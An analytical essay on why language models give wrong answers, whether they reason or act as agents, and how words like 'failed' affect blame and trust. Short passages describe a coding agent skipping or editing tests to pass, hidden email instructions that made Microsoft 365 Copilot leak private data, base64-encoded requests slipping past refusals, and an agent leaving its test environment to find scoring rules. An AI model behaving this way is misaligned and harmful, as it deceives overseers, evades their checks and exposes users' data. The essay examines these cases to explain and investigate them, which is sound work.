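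In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how false answers can arise in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, some of the model's internal signals lead it to say that it doesn't know. If a question is about a familiar person or thing, "known entity" signals suppress this refusal and the model answers. They suggested that false answers often arise when these signals suppress the refusal even though the model lacks the requested fact. For example, the training data may mention a person often but never give their birthday.

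*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports similar signals in Gemma 2, a small model from Google. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks a model's activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these patterns distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones. By changing their strength, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about people and things it knew, or invent facts about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused. The signals therefore help determine the model's answers.

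An ordinary thermostat cannot detect whether its sensor is reliable. It would need a second sensor to do that, and the second sensor could also be wrong.

The finding also complicates the claim by Hicks, Humphries and Slater that true and false answers come from the same process. The arithmetic is the same, but a false answer may involve a particular signal that was active when it should not have been. If later training gave the refusal mechanism the function of stopping the model from answering when it doesn't know the answer, then the mechanism failed to perform that function. This is likely the closest a model with undamaged weights will come to a malfunction, although Floridi, Fresco and Primiero would still blame the design, because every copy of the model has the same flaw.

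### Right inside, wrong outside

A model can also give a wrong answer while its internal states indicate the right one. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) gives the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington State but also assigns a high probability to the right answer, Olympia. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports more extreme cases, in which a model scored the right answer above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

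Other researchers use probes, simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal numbers. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) used one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was often more accurate than the model's own answers. The difference was largest on tests of reasoning, truthfulness and bias, and smaller on tests of factual knowledge. According to *Structured but Silent* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell found in 2023 that a model's internal states can track whether a statement is true while its output confidently asserts a falsehood.

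A successful probe shows only that the model contains the information, not that it uses it, so the probe doesn't establish that the model knew the right answer and failed to say it. Similarly, a mechanic may be able to tell a car's speed from the pitch of its engine, even though the speedometer doesn't use the pitch.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation of some of these cases. The researchers asked models whether a conclusion followed from certain premises. In half of the problems, they had changed one detail so that the conclusion did not follow. The models' internal evidence distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones better than their answers did, and the researchers found that the models lost the verdict only at the last step.

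For instance, suppose a model answers "yes" whenever its score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no":

| Conclusion | Follows from the premises? | Score for "yes" minus score for "no" | Answer with the threshold at 0 | Answer with the threshold at 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 3.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | 2.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | 1.1 | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | 0.6 | Yes | No |

With the threshold at 0, the model is right half the time, no better than chance, although its scores rank the conclusions perfectly. In the study, adding four worked examples to the prompt centred the scores on the threshold while leaving their order much the same. This raised the model's accuracy to 82 per cent.

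The thermostat is a good comparison in this case. A sensor that reads 3 degrees high still ranks rooms correctly from cold to warm, and the owner can compensate by turning the dial. James Reason's term "slip" also seems to fit, because the error occurs only at the last step. But the error is a slip only if the model intended to do something else, and a table of scores doesn't show that it did.

### Steps that do not appear in the answer

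Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that a model is in a position to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect what the model writes now or later. If h(ℓ, t) is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for the token at position t, the researchers compute

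J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ at or after t

Averaging over a thousand samples of text separates a general tendency to produce a word from the peculiarities of one passage. Researchers can derive a pattern for each word in the vocabulary from J(ℓ) and use these patterns to see which words are strongly active while the model works on a question.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although neither the sentence nor the model's answer, 8, contains the word. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. In a set of 50 questions that required an unstated step like this, replacing the pattern produced the corresponding answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54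 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The researchers also gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became dominant at successively later layers, in the order a person would calculate them.

The researchers then removed the ten most active patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Doing this over a wide range of layers reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on questions with an unstated step almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The removal did less harm on school mathematics problems if the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then rely on the written text.

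This is much more than a thermostat has, because a thermostat's reading directly controls a switch, while the pattern for a country can help a model name that country's capital, language or continent. But the method detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, some of the word lists it produces make no sense to the researchers, and many of the replacements failed.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

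A thermostat with a miscalibrated sensor makes the same error whenever the room is at the same temperature. A language model may answer the same question rightly in one attempt and wrongly in the next, because the software often picks tokens at random. Hägele and colleagues therefore measured how much of a model's error is consistent, using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

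The bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and the variance is how much the individual answers differ from their average. The term "error-incoherence" refers to the share of the error that comes from variance (variance/error).

The formula is easy to apply to yes-or-no questions if a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0. If a system gets a question wrong with probability p, its average score on that question is p, so bias² is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to p, the error rate. The table compares two systems that each answer ten questions many times.

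| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Always wrong on two questions, always right on the other eight | Wrong one time in five on every question |
| Error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Average bias² | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Average variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 80% |
| Error rate if one takes the majority of five answers | 20% | About 6% |

System A resembles a thermostat whose sensor reads 3 degrees high. With the dial at 20, it wrongly signals that the room is warm enough whenever the temperature is between 17 and 20, and checking again gives the same result. System B resembles a thermostat with a loose contact that gives the wrong signal one time in five at any temperature. Repeated checks help here if the wrong signals are independent.

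Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Difficulty might have explained this result, since harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about as accurate.

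Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error that came from variance stayed the same or rose in larger models, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance but left the bias unchanged, as with systems A and B.

In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

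They conclude that when capable systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence is limited because they chose tasks with clear targets, where they believe the training objectives matched what the developers wanted. Where the objectives don't match, they expect consistent errors to become more important as models improve. The models they tested are also no longer the most capable.

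A large bias doesn't prove that a system has the wrong goal. A room will settle at about 17 degrees if the thermostat is set to 20 and its sensor reads 3 degrees high, or if the sensor is accurate and somebody has set the dial to 17. The room's temperature alone isn't enough to tell which happened. An archer with shaky hands is still aiming at the target, so a large variance doesn't prove that a system has no goal.

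### Two formal tests for agents

Researchers have tried to turn Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent, into mathematics. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device description lists how the system responds to each input, and an agent description states a goal and assumes that the system chooses actions that serve it. If D is the probability that all device descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and G is the probability that all agent descriptions give to it, then

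P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

This assumes agents and devices are equally likely beforehand. In one version of the test, a description L bits long has a weight of 2^−L, so shorter descriptions count for more.

Orseau and colleagues say that the thermostat is a borderline case of an agent. The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". If each takes 30 bits to state, both predict every switch, and all other descriptions are ignored, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is one half. If the goal could be stated in 25 bits, the probability would rise to 32/33, or about 97 per cent. The result for a thermostat therefore depends heavily on the language used for the descriptions.

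Whether a system is simpler to describe as a device or by its goal depends less on the language used for the description when the system is the network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, than when it is a thermostat. Described as a device, the network is a very long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas its goal of winning at Go is easy to state.

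Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe might then count as an agent that wants to stop the water. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The squares are icy, so it reaches the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so going right gives the mouse a 70 per cent chance of cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gives it 30 per cent. If the cheese were moved to the left 90 per cent of the time and the mouse learned this, it would go left instead, whereas the rock would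 not change if the pipe became wider.

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that the heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room was cold, so it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

| | Is it simpler to describe by a goal? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? |
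|---|---|---|
| A thermostat | Neither description is clearly simpler | No |
| A thermostat together with its designers | Not considered | Yes |
| A rock that happens to block a pipe | Possibly, which is the objection to this test | No |
| A trained network for playing Go, with fixed weights | Yes | Usually not, though its training process would |

The tests give different results for the trained network. Kenton and colleagues say that a network trained by rewards generally won't adapt once its weights are fixed, so they count the training process as the agent.

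A language model is harder to classify. Its weights are fixed too, but users can give it new information. If a model controls a heating system through written commands and a user tells it that "heat" now cools the room, the model may switch to the other command. If it adapts reliably to many such changes, it behaves more like the mouse than like the thermostat, at least in this task.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes the test in *Discovering Agents* because two causal diagrams of essentially the same situation can give different results. It proposes a continuous measure of how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. Such a measure fits Dennett's view that there is no exact point at which an improved thermostat becomes a believer.

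### Similar bugs with different causes

In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) argues that programming errors by people and language models can look alike but have fundamentally different causes. He defines an architecture of error as the system of causes that produces a programmer's or a model's characteristic failures. In people, it includes limited attention and memory, tiredness, cognitive biases and pressure from clients. In a model, it consists of statistical patterns learned from training data.

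A person may leave a security hole in a program because she has never heard of that kind of attack or is rushing to meet a deadline. A model may leave the same hole because many programs in its training data had it. Chacón Sartori also imagines that somebody preparing training data accidentally replaces the C++ output command "cout" with Python's "print" in every C++ program. A model trained on this data would keep writing faulty C++, even though training had worked as intended.

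Anyone who has to prevent the next error needs to know what caused the last one. An extra day might be enough for a person who made an error while rushing to meet a deadline, but it would make no difference to the model.

Chacón Sartori goes further and claims that a model cannot recognize its own failures, and that current models cannot signal that they don't know something. The evidence is against the strong version of this claim. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no answer to about half of the SimpleQA questions, and the refusal signals in Claude 3.5 Haiku partly explain how a model can decline to answer. Anthropic also reports that when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, an internal pattern for "ERROR" becomes active. These signals can be wrong. Developers' training choices helped shape them, but people also learn from others what counts as an error.

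He contrasts human reasoning, which he considers often symbolic and step by step, with a model's "distributed probabilistic vectors". This compares a person's thoughts with a model's machinery. A description of the brain as cells exchanging electrical and chemical signals wouldn't show any steps either. And a model's vectors can contain successive steps, as the order in which 21, 42 and 49 appeared in Opus 4.5 shows.

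Even if models' errors always had different causes from people's, this wouldn't settle whether models reason. Two pupils who can both reason may get the same sum wrong for different reasons.

### Why a more complicated device need not reason

The differences between thermostats and networks also do not prove that networks reason. Having many internal states is not enough. A weather simulation tracks millions of temperatures, pressures and wind speeds, and its forecasts are sometimes wrong, but few people would say that it reasons about the weather.

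Passing a test for agents doesn't show that a system reasons, either. Orseau and colleagues point out that the Go network may invite the intentional stance even though it is entirely reactive, meaning that it goes straight from a board position to a move without searching through possible continuations. And a thermostat would need only one more rule to adapt to a change in the effects of its actions, such as a reversed heater. The rule would swap the thermostat's signals if the room got colder for ten minutes while the heating was on.

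The spider experiment is better evidence of reasoning, because changing what an intermediate step represented changed the conclusion accordingly. If reasoning means reaching a conclusion by steps that depend on the content of the premises, Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done a little of it. But the experiment used questions the model could answer, and it doesn't show that the model's false answers generally come from bad reasoning.

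Researchers could run the experiment in reverse to find out which step led to a particular false answer. Suppose a model says that the animal that spins webs has six legs. If the pattern for "ant" is active, and replacing it with the pattern for "spider" changes the answer to eight, then the model misidentified the animal. If the pattern for "spider" was active all along, the model probably identified the animal correctly but got the number of legs wrong.

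## Do people who read failure words infer a mind?

People who hear that a model failed may infer that it reasons, even though the statement doesn't say so. Only experiments can show how often they do. The most relevant ones describe an AI system as an agent to some readers and as a tool to others, and measure how much the readers blame it, trust it or credit it with a mind. None varies only the word "failed", so they are indirect evidence about failure words.

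Blame and belief in a mind are also different things. A driver may blame the brakes for an accident without supposing that brakes think.

### Blame and credit

In October 2018, Christie's sold a portrait generated by a machine-learning algorithm for $432,500. The auction house had advertised it as the creation of an artificial intelligence, but all the money went to the art collective that had selected and printed the image. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) used the case in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* to test whether wording affects who gets the credit. They told some participants that a human artist had used an AI system as a tool, and others that the AI system was an artist.

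Participants who read about an AI artist held the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible for the result, and the human artist less responsible. The published statistics imply a sample of about 320 people and differences of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. When participants divided an award or fine of $400,000 among the people involved, the differences for the artist and the technologist were larger, at about 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. Describing the AI as an agent therefore shifted responsibility between people as well as from people to the machine.

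However, the AI artist also acted more independently in the story. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether this behaviour or the language made the difference.

In another experiment, researchers asked participants how human-like the AI seemed, without varying the language. Those who found it more human-like tended to hold it more responsible, and the correlation was stronger when the picture had broken copyright law (0.50) than when it had sold at a prestigious auction (0.21). People use failure words mostly about bad outcomes, so seeing the system as human-like may matter more where those words are used.

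Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested wording much closer to "the system failed". In their story, a medical chatbot called Dr. A.I. recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people then end up in hospital, and one dies. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error" when it recommended the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The researchers asked 122 students to rate, from 1 to 100, how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

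| Average responsibility | "Made an error" | "Was generated by" |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The average responsibility ratings hardly differ. But many students gave the AI a rating of exactly 0, 50 or 100, so Petersen and Almor consider the averages uninformative and rely on a statistical model that includes the students' experience with AI. According to the model, students with little experience held the AI more responsible if they read that it had made an error (p = 0.032), and students with more experience did not. Also according to the model, this wording led students to hold the company less responsible, although the company's average rating was slightly higher.

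This is weak evidence that "made an error" affects blame, and weaker evidence that it suggests a mind. In the version with "made an error", Dr. A.I. also "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew", and these words may have caused the whole effect. The researchers expected the wording to affect ratings by making readers think of the chatbot as human-like. But the students' general tendency to see things as human-like, measured by a questionnaire, did not help predict their ratings.

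Who else appears in the story can make a larger difference. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that average blame for a human in the scenario fell from about 50 to about 36 when the scenario also included the AI's developer, while ratings of the AI did not change. So a report that leaves out the developer may lead readers to blame the user more, whichever verb it uses for the AI.

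Assigning blame is also different from deciding who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an experiment in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. It also cites conflicting results about cars. In one study, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. In another, they blamed the automated driver less when it and a human driver had both erred.

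### Trust and belief in a mind

Critics of human-like language often worry that it makes people trust AI systems too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* with 954 participants and 16 fictional products, such as tutoring apps and drones. They described each product twice, once with human-like language, such as the verbs "know" and "decide", and once without. Each participant saw pairs of similar products, one described in each way, and chose one product from each pair.

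When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants chose the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 cases (51 per cent), not significantly different from half. The result was almost the same when they were asked which product would give its users better output.

The exceptions depended on the product. In the first round of the study, participants chose descriptions of recommender systems and personal assistants that used words for thinking 56.5 per cent of the time. In the second round, the researchers described the same products with words for acting, such as "collect" and "monitor", and participants still preferred these descriptions (55 per cent). Participants chose descriptions that used words for thinking, now applied to tutoring and shopping apps, only 49.8 per cent of the time. If words for thinking increased trust by themselves, they should have increased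 trust in the apps too.

A study that forces people to choose can't show how much they trust either product. Some participants commented that they distrusted both and had picked the one that could do less harm.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 470 participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Before rating, participants watched either no video or one of three videos, each less than five minutes long, based on Dennett's three stances. One video explained the mechanism that produces the text (the physical stance), one presented language models as tools for certain tasks (the design stance), and one presented them as companions with intentions (the intentional stance).

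| Average rating | Companion video | Other videos or none |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video increased belief in a mind, but it raised ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by only about half a point. The cognitive ratings were above the middle of the scale even without the video. Cognitive capacities include remembering and reasoning, so before people read that a language model has failed, many of them probably already think that such models reason.

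People who watched the companion video believed more strongly that the models had minds, but trusted their outputs less (4.31) than people who watched the tool video (4.77). In a follow-up with 604 participants, Chen and colleagues asked factual questions and supplied answers from a fictitious language model, some of which contradicted themselves. For example, one answer described diving at the sunken city of Port Royal as possible and then as banned. People who had watched the video about the mechanism were less likely to rely on such answers. A mechanical description may help people notice errors, even though it doesn't change how much of a mind they attribute to the model.

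The most direct test of wording had mostly null results. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. For example, one version says nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other says nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". US participants read seven or eight pages and answered questions before and after. In one type of question, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility after a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours.

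The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 3 in favour of no effect means the results were three times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. When they combined the data for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect and one was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven outcomes favoured no effect and five were inconclusive, including how responsible the AI itself was. The remaining outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, gave weak evidence for an effect.

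Opinions did change in another group, which read articles warning of catastrophic risks and afterwards had a much less favourable view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000). Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may respond more to the substance of a text than to its human-like language. They mention a similar null result in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025), which tested those two labels for AI in cars on 478 participants.

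This also helps explain why the companion video had an effect. The video made claims about what language models are, while the edits to the articles changed only the wording of their claims. The studies also measured different things. Hou and colleagues asked about responsibility, jobs and safety, not about whether AI has a mind, so their results don't rule out an effect on that belief. They also don't rule out a gradual effect from years of reading such language.

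Readers also get ideas about AI minds from using the products. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* cites evidence that reading as few as three answers from a language model leads people to attribute greater mental capacities to it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that some products show labels such as "reflecting" and "planning" while the user waits for an answer. For someone who sees these labels every day, a headline saying that the system failed may add little to the impression that it has a mind.

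### Shanahan's advice, and what a ban would cost

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, advises people to keep in mind how language models work when talking about them. A bare model produces likely continuations of a text. If it answers "Burundi" when asked which country is south of Rwanda, Shanahan would not say that it literally knows this. He accepts that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but an encyclopedia doesn't believe anything.

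He doesn't want to ban mental words. People say that a watch doesn't realize the clocks have changed, and this is harmless because nobody tells the watch to pay more attention. People more easily forget that such talk is shorthand when it is about language models, because telling a model to think step by step can improve its answers. For example, a user who hears that a chatbot "forgot" her nut allergy may expect it to be more careful next time, as an embarrassed friend would be. But unless the software stores a note about the allergy or somebody changes the model, the next conversation may go wrong in the same way.

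Shanahan also advises distinguishing the bare model from the system that contains it. He thinks the concept of belief applies better when a system can use tools, process images or act in the world, because it can then check what it says. The distinction is also useful for describing failures. If a chatbot has a search engine but gives an out-of-date answer without using it, "the chatbot failed to check" describes the error better than "the model lacked the information".

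A complete ban on mentalistic language would make some behaviour harder to describe. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier research on language in apes, warns against using such language unduly but allows that words for intentions can be reasonable in a description. On its account, a model deceives someone only if it gives them false information while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the facts. "The model produced a false sentence" leaves out whether the model had that accurate representation. This matters for correcting the model, because giving it the right information may help if it lacked that information, but not if it already had it.

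Banning mental words would also make behaviour harder to predict. Suppose a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run code, keeps skipping the tests meant to check its work. An engineer could list each occasion without using any mental words. But if she says that the agent is trying to get a passing result by any means, she can predict that it may also edit the test file if she stops it from skipping tests. If the agent never does anything like this, her description was wrong.

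The experiments don't justify a ban on mental words either, since wording alone has little or no effect. It is reasonable to use a mental word when it supports a prediction that a plainer word doesn't, and to say what evidence would count against using it. When the plainer wording works equally well, as "the answer was wrong" usually does, there is no reason to write "the model was mistaken".

### Incident reports and the law

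Official definitions mostly use words that don't suggest a mind. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to certain harms, such as injury or damage to property. The European Union's AI Act uses "malfunctioning" in its definition of a serious incident.

A definition that covered only malfunctions in the narrow sense would miss many harmful errors. If a chatbot with no broken part recommends a dangerous cure, a lawyer could argue that it did not malfunction. The OECD's definition avoids this problem because it also covers development and use. The AI Act refers to an incident or malfunctioning, so it doesn't require a broken part either.

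*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses more psychological language. It divides the causes of incidents into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as a malicious web page) and "cognitive errors", which are flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts. For example, a coding agent adding payments to a website makes an error of observation if it overlooks part of the existing code, and an error of understanding if it doesn't realize that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly. It makes an error of decision if it builds its own form for card details instead of using a safer one, and an error of action if it leaves out the code that deals with failed payments.

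Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour, and say that the category does not imply "a human-like mental state". That definition is consistent, but if "it misunderstood the request" only describes the output, it can't also explain it. For instance, some models comply with a malicious request written in a code called base64, though they would refuse it in plain English. Ezell and colleagues call this a failure of understanding. An investigator could test this explanation by having the model decode the request before answering. If the model then refuses, it probably hadn't recognized what the request said. If it decodes the request correctly and still complies, the explanation was wrong.

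They rightly treat such categories as a source of hypotheses. But a newspaper may repeat "the agent misunderstood" without the definition or the test.

Ezell and colleagues' analysis of a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows why it helps to describe an error in several ways. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private information. Possible explanations are that the surrounding software did not filter the email, that an attacker planted the instructions, or that the assistant did not distinguish them from the user's requests. All three may be true, and each suggests a different remedy. They add that the assistant may instead have recognized the instructions as malicious and complied anyway, which investigators could not determine without more detailed records.

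### Misconfiguration or motive

Choosing words is harder when developers are testing an AI agent's skills in a closed environment and the agent gets into an outside computer that it was not supposed to reach. A report could say that somebody misconfigured the environment, that the agent malfunctioned, or that it seemed motivated to find out how the test was scored.

| Wording | What it explains | What one should expect if it is true | Who would have to act |
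|---|---|---|---|
| "The test was misconfigured" | Why the agent could reach the computer | Closing the connection blocks this route | The people who set up the test |
| "The agent malfunctioned", in the narrow sense | Why this copy behaved unlike others | An undamaged copy does not do the same | The people who maintain the software and hardware |
| "The agent was motivated by finding out how the test was scored" | Why it used the connection | It looks for other routes to the scoring rules | The people who trained the agent |

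A misconfiguration and a motive can both help explain an incident. An unlocked door explains how a burglar got in, but not why he wanted to. A report that mentions only the misconfiguration may therefore lead readers to expect closing the connection to end the problem, while one that mentions only the motive may distract them from the people who left the connection open.

The claim about motive needs more evidence, because a record of which computers the agent contacted doesn't show why it contacted them. The agent's chain of thought may mention the scoring rules, but it is not always a faithful account of what produced the behaviour. Testers could repeat the test with the scoring rules openly available. If the agent then stopped looking for outside computers, that would support the claim. It would show that the description predicts the agent's behaviour, as Dennett's intentional stance requires,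 but not that the agent has desires like a person's.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". This is possible, but it may not always work. In the experiment on AI art, describing the AI as an agent made participants hold the technologist more responsible. Readers who are told that an agent was looking for the scoring rules may ask who trained it to behave like that. If another company set up the test, the developer can find it more convenient to say "The test was misconfigured".
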